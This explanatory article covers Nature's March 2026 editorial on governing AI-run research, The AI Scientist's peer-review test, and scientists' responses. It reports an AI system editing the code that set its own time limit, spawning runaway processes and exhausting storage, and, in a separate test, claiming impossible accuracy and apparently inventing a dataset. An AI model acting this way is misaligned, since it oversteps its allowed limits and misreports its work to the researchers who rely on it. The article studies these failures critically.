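# Nature's March 2026 editorial on governing research done by AI

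## What had The AI Scientist done that led Nature to write about it?

On 25 March 2026 the weekly science journal Nature published a research paper and an editorial on the same subject. The paper described The AI Scientist, a computer system that carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. Outside specialists assess Nature's research papers before the editors accept them. Its editorials are short, unsigned pieces that give the journal's own opinion, and outside specialists do not review them. According to people who commented on it, this editorial called on research institutions, funders and publishers to respond to systems like The AI Scientist.

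A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns to predict text and can write computer code and operate software tools. An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project with little human direction. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are large annual conferences, which also host workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme with a lower bar for papers. Many researchers post preprints, which are public copies of papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

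Eight people wrote the research paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They declare that six of them are employees of or consultants for Sakana AI, a machine-learning company in Tokyo. The principal investigator, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, takes no pay from the company. Nature received the manuscript in July 2025 and accepted it in February 2026, after comments from four reviewers. The team also posted a version with the paper's long supplement and a different order of names, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). Most of the detail on how people chose the machine's papers comes from that version.

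When Sakana AI announced the Nature paper, it described a year and a half of work on The AI Scientist. The company released the first version in 2024, which needed a human-made program as its starting point. A second version, which didn't need one, followed in the spring of 2025, and one of its papers passed human peer review at a workshop. The Nature paper brings both versions together and measures how the output changes with better models and more computing power.

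### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist is a program with no LLM of its own. It sends instructions to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, runs the code they return, and passes the results to the next step. It works in four phases.

A user names an area of machine learning, and The AI Scientist starts by prompting an LLM to build up an archive of possible projects, each with a title, a rationale and a plan for experiments. In one version, the prompt instructs the LLM to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and discards any idea too close to existing work.

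In the experimental phase, an LLM writes code, the pipeline runs it, and the model records the results in the style of a laboratory journal. In the third phase, the write-up, the model uses those notes to fill in a blank conference template section by section. It searches for related literature over as many as 20 rounds and writes down a reason for each citation before using it. Finally, the Automated Reviewer scores the paper. It produces five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and merges them into one recommendation to accept or reject. According to the team's figures, it agrees with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another.

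The two versions differ mainly in how they run experiments. In the template-based version, a person supplies a working program, for example one that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on that program and runs up to five experiments in a fixed order, each limited to two hours. When code crashes, a coding assistant reads the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times. Ideas in this version can never differ much from the template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the preprint on the second version, also criticizes the first version's research as often "short-sighted".

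The template-free version writes its own starting program and replaces the fixed sequence with a tree search. Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, code, results, graphs and any error messages. The system runs several nodes at once. If a node crashes, or if a model that can read images finds its graphs misleading or unlabelled, the system marks the node as buggy and may create a child node to repair it. An LLM selects the most promising working nodes based on measured performance and the quality of their graphs, and the system creates child nodes to improve on them.

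This search has four stages. The system starts with a preliminary investigation to establish that the idea runs at all. It then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Next, it carries out the main research agenda. Finally, it runs ablation studies, which remove or alter one component at a time to find out what each contributes. At the end of each stage, an LLM picks the most promising node, and the next stage builds only on that node. For the workshop test, the team allotted 21 nodes to the preliminary stage and 12 to each of the others, with at most an hour of running time per node.

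The AI Scientist does all of this on a computer and cannot do lab work or recruit patients. The team chose machine learning because experiments in that field usually need only code and data. Lu and colleagues expect the method to work in any field where machines, or people acting for them, can run the experiments and return the data.

### Three papers among forty-three

The result that drew most attention came when the team submitted three of the system's papers for human review at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the top conferences in machine learning. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects work on the limits of deep learning, including reasonable ideas that failed. The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test beforehand, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia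 approved the protocol because the reviewers were in effect the subjects of an experiment.

The reviewers assessed 43 papers in all. They knew that AI had produced some of them but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated. The team had also committed in advance to withdrawing its papers after review, whatever their scores.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet that threshold. The organisers told the team that the successful paper would in all likelihood have gone into the programme if it had not been withdrawn. The paper therefore passed the first round of review but never received a formal final decision.

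The paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", addressed the trouble neural networks are known to have with new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist proposed adding a penalty during training to discourage large jumps between the network's representations of successive inputs. It tested this on artificial arithmetic problems with an LSTM, an older type of network for handling sequences. The penalty did not help and sometimes made things worse. This negative result suited a workshop on disappointing ideas. The team had also steered the system towards such a result by including the workshop's theme and instructions for writing papers on negative results in its prompts.

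The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If each of three papers had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in about 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore no sign of unusual quality, though it doesn't prove poor quality either, because three average papers would yield one acceptance or none about a fifth of the time. Three papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The test does show that reviewers who were on the alert for machine-made papers recommended one.

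The team also reviewed the papers itself, to a higher standard. It judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. It found that the successful paper never properly explained why the penalty should work, which the workshop's reviewers had also noticed. The paper also credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

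When the team read the code, it found a more serious flaw. The program had drawn its training and test problems at random from the same generator without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. This overlap affects the study's central question, which was how networks handle problems they have not seen before. Yamada and colleagues do not list it among the workshop reviewers' main criticisms, which were requests for more intuition, other kinds of network and a wider range of tasks.

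In one review the team reproduces, the reviewer who gave the 7 described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden state, its internal memory. It actually acted on the input embeddings, the numerical codes for the incoming symbols, and the team had singled out the paper's unclear wording on this point as likely to mislead. In another, one of the reviewers who gave a 6 chose a confidence level of 2, which on that form means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper. Reviews of human-written papers can have the same problems, and workshop reviewers do not normally audit code, but these problems make the scores weaker evidence of whether the science was right.

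### What "fully AI-generated" covers

Sakana AI calls the three submitted manuscripts "unedited", and by the team's account nobody rewrote a sentence, corrected a figure or repaired the code. But people chose which of the system's many outputs went forward, selecting first among ideas, then among attempts at the experiments, and then among drafts, and Yamada and colleagues report the counts.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Drafts written | Outcome |
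|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Scored above the threshold |
| Label noise calibration | 25 (same pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

Three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts. The team threw out drafts with broken citations, missing figures or too many pages, and a simple script could have caught most of those. Other checks needed a researcher's judgement, such as whether an idea was within the reach of current LLMs, or whether an experiment really tested its hypothesis. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Robert Lange, Yutaro Yamada and Shengran Hu each read and validated many of the system's papers to pick the submissions.

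For the pest-detection paper, people also chose several real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture and public health.

Lu and colleagues defend the filtering by saying that it changed nothing in the papers themselves. They argue that without it, the system would still have produced the same three manuscripts, along with many others, at a greater total cost. This is a sound answer to the question of whether a machine can produce a manuscript that reviewers recommend, with no human writing or editing the text. One such manuscript is enough to show that it can, however many others were discarded.

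The defence is weaker support for the stronger claim that the system does research by itself to workshop standard. Some of the 34 unsubmitted drafts might have passed review, but experts tried to pick the best three and two of those failed, so the pass rate for unfiltered output is probably lower than one in three. Judging which results to pursue is also a large part of a scientist's work, and here people did much of it. Yamada and colleagues concede that the system lacks "taste", an expert's sense of whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

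The team describes the "greater total cost" as the expense of running The AI Scientist, but submitting every draft would also have nearly doubled the work of the workshop's reviewers, adding 37 machine-made drafts to the 40 or so other papers. The team avoided this by filtering the drafts first, but a user who cared less about the reviewers' time could skip that step.

Whether the paper was the first of its kind depends on the same definitions. Yamada and colleagues call it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard peer review, while the corresponding sentence in Nature leaves out the word "first". Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* recounts competing claims from two rivals. The Autoscience Institute says that ICLR workshops accepted its system's papers earlier. Intology says that its system, Zochi, got a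 paper into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, which has a higher standard for acceptance than any workshop, although people checked the results and corresponded with the reviewers. Yamada and colleagues reply that people edited Autoscience's papers and wrote their sections on related work, and that Zochi's makers describe its process as a collaboration between humans and AI. These are competitors' descriptions of one another, but they show that The AI Scientist's case is distinctive more for the absence of human editing, the published code and the published record of the selection than for the quality of the paper.

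### Failures, cost and an outside test

Lu and colleagues acknowledge the system's weaknesses. Its ideas are often naive or underdeveloped. The code may not implement the idea it is meant to test, experiments contain mistakes, and the method lacks rigour. Manuscripts repeat figures and include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), such as inaccurate citations.

The supplement gives examples of errors. One paper from the template-based version named the wrong type of graphics processor, though the model had no way to tell which type the team had used. It also reported a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. In experiments on language models, the system sometimes leaked information about upcoming text into the model's input, which makes a model look far better at predicting text than it is. Yamada and colleagues advise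 readers not to take the scientific content at face value and to treat the papers as hints that practitioners might follow up.

A run of the template-free version takes from several hours to about 15 hours, the limit the team set. Clune told Scientific American that the paper that passed cost around $140, and called the system's papers "okay but not great". If $140 is the price of a single run, the paper cost more in total, because it came from eight experimental attempts and 24 drafts, and researchers spent working hours reading them.

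The first version, which Sakana AI advertised in 2024 at about $15 a paper, was cheaper and worse. Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the most thorough outside test, described in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They installed the system and had it look for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied a template and two seed ideas, and the system added ten more.

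The AI Scientist judged all twelve ideas to be novel. Several were not, including micro-batching (a well-known way of splitting up training data) and both seed ideas, which the researchers had taken from existing work. The novelty check appeared to match keywords without analysing the content of the literature. Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system could not fix its coding errors. In one that did run, the system should have compared four settings of a parameter but used the same value throughout, then reported an advantage that the method's design rules out.

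The system produced seven manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five sources, most of them old, and one manuscript still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious faults. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline" and thought a lecturer who did not look closely might let it pass.

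They were still impressed by how little money and time the papers took. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and each took about three and a half hours of human work, not counting installation. (Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, a report on the Nature paper for the broadcaster DW, gave the three and a half hours as the machine's time, but in the study they are human working time.) Their test used only one dataset, one topic and one LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

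Beel and colleagues' findings are best read as history, because they concern a version that Sakana AI had replaced well before the Nature paper appeared. The later version removed some causes of the faults they found. It writes its own starting code, can fetch datasets from a public library, and puts far more effort into debugging. But some of the faults persisted in milder form, and the paper that passed review in 2025 had a misattributed citation and a flawed test set.

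Lu and colleagues emphasized that the system's papers scored higher when it used newer models or was allowed to run more experiments per paper. With the most recent models they tried, the average paper scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. All these scores came from the Automated Reviewer, so the trend is only as reliable as its scoring. In UBC's press release, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), Hu looked ahead to a system that uses its discoveries to become better at making them.

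The workshop test was about a year old when Nature published it, and the tools have advanced since. In October 2026 Sakana AI released the code of a successor built on newer coding agents. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that can assist a human researcher or work on its own. Its autonomous work included an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven simulated control tasks not used in its training.

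### The dangers the team named

In their Nature paper, Lu and colleagues warn that automating research papers could overwhelm peer review, inflate people's research credentials, eliminate scientists' jobs, and lead to uncredited reuse of others' ideas and to unethical or dangerous experiments.

The first two have a common source, since a person who can produce a passable manuscript in a day can send out many and collect the publications. Yamada and colleagues worry about "unscrupulous scientists" doing this. They offer two modest remedies, watermarking the system's papers as machine-made and calling for openness about what AI has written. Both depend on the user's honesty, as they acknowledge when they add that organisations will have to police those who act dishonestly.

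Even with an honest user, the system can fail to credit other people's ideas, because it can reinvent published work without finding the original. It also has fewer chances than a human scientist to hear from a colleague that the work has already been done. The team also reports a case in which the system proposed an idea first, and a human group later pursued it with better execution and published the work in a physics journal.

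The team says little about jobs beyond urging scientists and society to discuss the matter soon. It expects such systems to work alongside researchers in the near term, for instance by screening ideas.

The examples of dangerous experiments are hypothetical. A system with access to an automated laboratory might create a harmful substance while looking for new biological materials, and one asked to invent software might write malware. The problems the team saw in its own runs were less serious. The AI Scientist once wrote code that kept relaunching itself, so processes multiplied out of control. Another time it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments overran their time limit, it sometimes tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The team had put few barriers between the system and the computer it ran on, and now recommends strict isolation,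 with restricted internet access and caps on storage and processes.

Because of these concerns, Lu and colleagues did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it, so the papers were withdrawn. They call developing such norms "a critical next step" but do not propose any. One difficulty for any such norms, according to Yamada and colleagues, is that telling reviewers a paper came from a machine may prejudice them against it, so it might be fairer to have them judge the science first.

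## What did the editorial ask for, and was any of it new?

Lu and colleagues had called for norms on automated research without proposing any. On 25 March 2026, the day Nature published their paper, it also ran an editorial entitled "AI scientists are changing research — institutions, funders and publishers must respond". The institutions, mainly universities and research institutes, hire and promote scientists, while funders decide which projects get money and publishers decide which papers enter the journals. This account of the editorial relies on published commentary, not the editorial's own text.

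### What commentators say it contained

Jim Shimabukuro, editor of the online ETC Journal, wrote the fullest description of the editorial with help from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to this description, the editors argued that once AI systems can generate hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results on their own, all three groups must rethink how they organise, credit and govern research.

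Shimabukuro reports that the editors wanted funders to reconsider how they award grants, how they judge proposals and what infrastructure they pay for. The editors also worried about unequal access to powerful models. They asked who counts as the author of work done largely by a machine, who is responsible for its errors, and how people can keep real control over discovery. They thought rules were falling behind the technology and wanted institutions to adapt their evaluation and oversight to AI research agents.

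That is all fairly general. Shimabukuro mentions no deadline, model grant condition or new rule for authors, though the summary may leave out details that were in the editorial. There are also reasons to read the summary with some care. Its reference list still contains stray labels from the Bing search engine and gives one article a different identifier from the one listed by CACHE, an organisation that promotes computing in chemical engineering. Shimabukuro also uses the editorial as an example to argue that thoughtful human writers "rehash" old ideas too, and a general summary makes it easier to find predecessors for the editorial.

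*It Was Never About How Capable AI Is. It’s About Who’s Accountable*, from Enago, a company that sells services to academic authors, may also describe the editorial. It lists three parts of "Nature's own response to the moment": openness about how researchers use models, a refusal to list AI as an author, and a call for researchers to submit their prompts and the model's responses as they would submit a dataset. Enago does not name the editorial and may instead mean Nature's general policies, which have ruled out AI authors since 2023. The request for prompts and responses is the most concrete proposal in either account, but only Enago reports it.

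Enago calls these measures sensible and necessary but objects that they suit an earlier stage of the technology, because they all assume a human author who vouches for every claim. Disclosure shows how much AI the author used, but it gives an editor no guidance when the human contribution has shrunk to "a prompt and a glance". Enago would expand the submission of prompts into a full record of how the work was done, detailed enough for someone to retrace it five years later.

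In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in PLOS Biology on 3 December, Trattner (2026) still saw a similar gap, objecting that journals ask whether authors used AI but not which of their decisions it influenced. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record while they work, so that others can check those choices. Such a record would have been useful for The AI Scientist's workshop papers, where people intervened mostly by choosing among ideas, experiments and drafts.

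### What an editorial can change

Nature's editorials are not binding, so universities and funders can ignore them without breaking any rule. Anyone can also dispute an editorial, as happened with a later one in Science, Nature's main American rival. On 16 July 2026, Science's editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, argued that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. A week later, Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai published ten objections, which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 carried as *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026) ("AI in scientific publishing is not slower, worse or more expensive"). Zhao accused Thorp of treating early faults as permanent and of blaming AI for a problem caused by "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to produce papers. Zhao saw almost no chance that Science would print the rebuttal and posted it on a personal channel instead. Most replies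 to an editorial in a leading journal reach far fewer people than the editorial does.

Publishers differ from the other two groups because a publisher, Springer Nature, owns Nature. Springer Nature can change the conditions under which its journals accept papers, and authors who want to publish there have to comply. Some editorials just explain such rules. HIFA (2025), a forum on health information, quotes an editorial from The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health, whose editors require authors to declare any use of generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and forbid reviewers to use it at any stage. The journal can enforce these rules by rejecting a paper or no longer using a reviewer.

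Publishers can also act together. Springer Nature reports in *Peer review in the age of AI* that it is working through STM, the academic publishers' trade association, on a common framework for AI use in preparing manuscripts, and that STM has released a draft for comment. Such self-regulation can be quick. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) says every major publisher issued disclosure requirements within months in 2023. But it also recommends adding measures above the publisher level that are binding or could become binding, and suggests tying them to, for example, the European Union's AI Act or national funders' rules. To spare poorer institutions, it would scale the requirements to the stakes and let researchers charge the cost of compliance to their grants.

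A publisher's rules apply only once someone submits a paper, so they cannot determine who gets a grant or a job, or whether an AI research agent may run an experiment. Nature can only try to persuade the people who make those decisions.

### Had others said it before?

Shimabukuro's main criticism is that almost every substantive concern in the editorial had already appeared elsewhere, and that the editors had summarised a consensus that had been forming since 2023 or 2024. Shimabukuro cites ten earlier texts in support. The three most important to the argument match the editorial to different degrees.

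The oldest of the three is "Rethinking research and generative artificial intelligence", an editorial in The Lancet from July 2024. As Shimabukuro describes it, the editors warned that paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), biased outputs, invented analyses and opaque training data could erode trust in research, and they called for disclosure, transparency and human oversight. "Use of generative artificial intelligence in medical research", a 2024 editorial in The BMJ by Islam and van der Schaar, called for journals and others to standardise their policies "to ensure accountability and maintain public trust". So the call for clearer responsibility was not new in 2026. However, The Lancet's editors were writing a few weeks before Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist, and the dangers Shimabukuro lists come mostly from people misusing AI or trusting it too much.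 A system that carries out the whole project raises a further problem, because an honest user may not know what it did.

The second is a column that the biologist Carl Bergstrom and Joe Bak-Coleman wrote for Nature's careers section in June 2025, "AI, peer review and the human activity of science". According to Shimabukuro, they argued that researchers who hand evaluation and writing over to AI lose something essential in judgement, responsibility and creativity. Bergstrom had already made a similar point. That March, Mind Matters (2025), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, quoted his remark "Writing is thinking" in a discussion of reviewers who let AI write their reports. The column is a precedent for the editors' reported worry about human control, but it is narrower, because it concerns scientists who delegate parts of their own work. Nothing in Shimabukuro's description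 deals with grants or with how a university should oversee an AI research agent.

The closest match in subject is "Towards agentic science for advancing scientific discovery", a September 2025 comment in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence by the chemical engineers Hongliang Xin, John Kitchin and Heather Kulik. Shimabukuro says it had already defined "agentic science" as the use of AI agents that reason, plan and act in digital and physical settings. Xin gives nearly the same definition in an interview, Virginia Tech's *Agentic science and the rise of the self-driving lab* (2025), where the digital setting is a supercomputer and the physical one is a laboratory. This definition covers more than The AI Scientist, which works only on a computer.

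The three engineers propose remedies mostly for the people who build and use such systems. CACHE's summary of the comment lists the main problems as hallucination, prompts that fail when the wording changes, and a lack of standard performance measures. The engineers call for standardised protocols, field-specific tests and human supervision. In the interview, Kitchin calls a "person in the loop" the most important safeguard and says that people should remain responsible for what they do in the lab. Shimabukuro is right that the editors were describing a known kind of system. But neither the interview nor the summary mentions funders or publishers, so the editors' demand that those bodies change does not come from this source.

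Shimabukuro's precedents for the demand on funders are weaker. One is a 2025 article in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence about how AI could expose or reduce bias in grant review. Another is a European Commission report from the same year, which lists obstacles to adopting AI in science, such as a shortage of computing power and skills, and recommends coordinated investment and governance. Both call for changes in research funding, but judging by Shimabukuro's descriptions, neither is mainly about what a funder should do when an applicant's research could be largely automated.

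The general concern is older than Shimabukuro suggests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces it to a 2022 report by the Council of Canadian Academies, *Leaps and Boundaries*, which found that AI was creating new "epistemic, methodological, and ethical challenges" for researchers. Other calls came shortly before Nature's. George Chalhoub argued in Times Higher Education for transparent and enforceable rules on AI in peer review, as the Berkman Klein Center's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* (2025) records. A month before the editorial, *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) warned of an AI arms race among students, scientists and institutions, and called for an urgent debate that would include humanities scholars.

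Shimabukuro is largely right about the individual points, but less convincing about the editorial as a whole, because none of the three main precedents, as described, makes the same demand of universities, funders and publishers together. AI systems had also changed. A machine can now write a paper that reviewers recommend, which makes an old warning about responsibility more pressing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that the question has shifted from whether scientists should use AI to how to allocate "authority, responsibility and control" when AI does a substantial part of the discovery.

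### Why repetition can still matter

Shimabukuro concedes that the editorial has value as a "high-profile synthesis and signal" to mainstream science, and adds that in fast-moving fields the novelty often lies in who repeats an idea, where, and with what authority. This largely answers the criticism. Unlike a research paper, an editorial that asks organisations to act does not need new ideas to succeed, as long as the right people read it and act. A vice-chancellor or the head of a funding agency is more likely to see an editorial in Nature than a comment by three chemical engineers in a specialist journal. Nature's editors had also just published the research that made the question pressing, which gave them some responsibility to say what should follow from it.

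If Shimabukuro's summary is fair, the editorial's request was vague, and Nature's prestige did not make it easier to carry out. A funder that agreed with all of it would still have had to work out what to put in its grant conditions.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (June 2026) is more specific. It lists six governance problems, including autonomous experimentation, and calls for concrete solutions to them. It also notes that funders and publishers were by then issuing guidance on AI in applications, peer review and publication, and that governments were drafting strategies.

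Nature's editors returned to the subject within two months. On 19 May 2026 the journal published papers on two more systems in which AI agents assist with discovery. Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site, lists an accompanying editorial called "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* (2026), a commentary on AI in the life sciences, described that editorial and a comment piece published with it as "pushing back on the whole project".

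## How did scientists react?

Scientists have said much more about the paper than about the editorial. The only full-length response to the editorial seems to be an article published the same day, in which Shimabukuro mainly asked whether the editorial's ideas were new. Nobody appears to have published a detailed case for or against what the editors wanted institutions, funders and publishers to do. The researchers journalists quoted that spring were discussing The AI Scientist or autonomous research in general, not the editorial.

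### Reactions to the paper

Scientific American described the paper's reception as lukewarm. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. But Schneider thought the student would be much slower than The AI Scientist and might need a full semester to get a first workshop paper accepted.

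Maria Liakata, who studies natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, criticised the system itself and saw no "real novelty" in it. This is a fair description of the system's parts, since the models came from other companies. But Lu and colleagues set out to show that a system could carry out the whole research process, which didn't require a new technique.

Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany, said that not all scientists would regard the workshop paper as properly peer reviewed. He made the remark, which Sachs quoted for DW, to Science Media Center Germany, a press office that gathers expert comment for journalists. The center's page *Prof. Dr. Jakob Macke* lists it under a title about the AI-generated study, not the editorial.

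Other scientists were more concerned about the number of papers to come. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expected AI-written papers to make things "much worse" and said journals and conferences usually can't detect them reliably. Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise the workshop, thought nobody could take the technology back.

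A poll that Nature released in June suggests that many scientists will use AI whether or not they trust it, which is one reason Schein may be right. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*, 63% of the 1,907 scientists who responded thought the risks of using AI to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, yet almost 60% believed they would fall behind without such tools. The poll covered AI tools in general, and 48% of respondents felt negative about AI while 30% felt positive.

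Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist whom DW also quoted, considered too much trust in AI's results the greatest risk and critical thinking the main defence. But critical thinking may not be enough for someone who sees only the finished paper. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave the second version of The AI Scientist a dataset with deliberate noise, which made near-perfect accuracy impossible. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reported in January that the system still claimed 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, seemed at times to have made up a dataset, analysed it, and reported the results as if they came from the original. A careful reader could easily miss this, so Shah wants journals to audit the logs and code as well.

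Undark also spoke to Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, who welcomed tools that make people better at science but called "automating ourselves out of the process" terrible. He did not know how to get such tools without that automation.

Jeff Clune, who led the project, expects a period of "slop and garbage" that peer review will have to handle, and later a time when AI is far better at science than people are. Few of the other scientists would dispute his first prediction. The second has started to come true in pure mathematics, sooner than the paper's lukewarm reviews might have suggested. On 20 May, less than two months after the paper came out, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved an 80-year-old conjecture. Mathematicians judged the solution good enough for the field's top journals, according to *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*,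 an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. But the AI Scientist wasn't involved in that result, and mathematics has the great advantage that computers can check proofs.

### Does science need autonomous systems?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, thinks science does not need autonomous AI. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, a June column for the Chicago Tribune, Hosseini (2026) rejected all the usual arguments for systems that plan and carry out research by themselves.

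Hosseini responds to the argument that autonomous research will speed up medical discoveries by saying that science improves health only when it follows human values, which people disagree about and can't easily turn into algorithms. Claims that autonomous research is cheap tend to leave out the cost of developing and maintaining the systems, environmental damage, human supervision, and work redone after errors. On climate change, Hosseini says the world already has enough data and plans but lacks the policies to act on them. Hosseini also distrusts guardrails, citing reports of AI systems that deceived users or ignored instructions, and a Financial Times investigation in which bypassing developers' protections took less than ten minutes.

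Hosseini would have people do the research and use AI to check and strengthen it where AI is reliable enough. This would reverse the usual arrangement of an autonomous system with a "human in the loop". Hosseini fears that otherwise people will become an add-on to their own science and lose control over what counts as science.

The point about cost is good, and the $140 workshop paper is an example. The reply on health is weaker. It shows that someone must decide what a medical research system is for and watch what it does, but a system supervised this way could still design and run its own experiments.

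The argument is weakest in fields where AI already produces results. Hosseini worries that people will struggle to evaluate or trust what an opaque system finds. A formal proof largely removes that worry, because a computer can check every step and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how anyone found it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that in October OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with formal proofs. If mathematicians followed Hosseini strictly, they would have to do without results like these until a person found them. Hosseini also says science needs tools for important work "that we cannot do alone", and a conjecture that people had failed to settle for 80 years would seem to qualify. Hosseini could make an exception for mathematics, but then the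 objection would no longer be to autonomy itself.

Biology is a harder case. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Still, some biological research already runs with little human help. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) describes a robot called Eve that studies brewer's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The system identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. Another laboratory could repeat a yeast experiment without knowing why the machine chose it, so the machine's opacity is less of a problem for checking individual findings than for understanding its choice of what to study.

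Patients have further protection. The two systems that Nature published in May help find treatments, and both teams said a scientist would always be in the loop. Nature Asia noted that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Those trials would be the same whether a person or a machine had proposed the drug.

Hosseini's case is therefore strongest where results take much less work to produce than to check, which is true of many of The AI Scientist's papers. It also applies, to some extent, to how companies describe their systems. In September Anthropic announced that a system of 950 AI agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. Some observers objected that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools, not from a lone artificial discoverer, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* ("AI companies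 that cast AI as the discoverer, and the mismatch with how science works"). But this objection is about who gets the credit, and the finding could be just as useful either way.

Scientists can't stop companies from building these systems, even if Hosseini is right that science doesn't need them. Journals and funders could refuse to reward the work, but they have little power over a company that publishes its results on its own website.

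### Could institutions change in time?

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Raul Jimenez of the University of Barcelona and nine co-authors assume that someone will build AI scientists. They argue that scientists should develop such systems because many fields have far more possible hypotheses than people could ever examine. They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "adjacent possible" for ideas already latent in existing knowledge. They think that most published research consists of working out these ideas, and that AI can do this on a huge scale. People would decide which possibilities matter and come up with the new concepts that change a field.

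Some of the ten helped to develop Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents, so they have a stake in the answer. In one demonstration, Denario found, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a type of physical inconsistency. But the ten don't claim that AI scientists, as they define them, exist yet. Current models, used alone, cannot reliably show that a hypothesis is false.

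Jimenez and colleagues support the development of AI for research, but they also demand that the institutions of science change. They compare such reforms to driving licences and the allocation of radio frequencies, which helped people to use new technologies widely. Without reform, they expect false results to enter the literature and then the training data of later models. They also fear that researchers who all consult the same few models will converge on the same methods. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett warned of such a "monoculture" in 2024. Among other things, Jimenez and colleagues suggest that papers carry a machine-readable record of how AI contributed, that a person authorise every physical experiment before an AI starts it, and that funders support unfashionable methods.

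Some of these changes could happen quickly. A company that rents out automated laboratories could decide on its own to require a logged human approval. Changing what universities and funders reward is much slower. Calls to stop judging scientists by how many papers they publish date back to a 2012 declaration, according to Heidari and Mohseni, who were still making the same case in 2026. By comparison, the AI Scientist went from its first version to a paper in Nature in less than two years.

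Scientists with access to good agents are going ahead without the reforms. In *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects researchers to start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* itself gives reasons to doubt that reform will keep up. It lists its recommendations as "open challenges", without dates. Its ten authors concede that nobody can currently enforce disclosure, that few funders track the diversity of methods they support, and that technical progress often outpaces the policy discussion. They also want institutions to change "in parallel" with the technology and do not ask developers to wait. If the reforms are late, their plan looks much like Clune's forecast, except that the garbage would take longer to clear.

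### Should people keep the judgement?

Liakata does not expect science to become fully autonomous. She would rather people and AI agents work together, with people able to scrutinise the process and contribute to it. AI agents still have poor research judgement, which is one reason to keep people involved.

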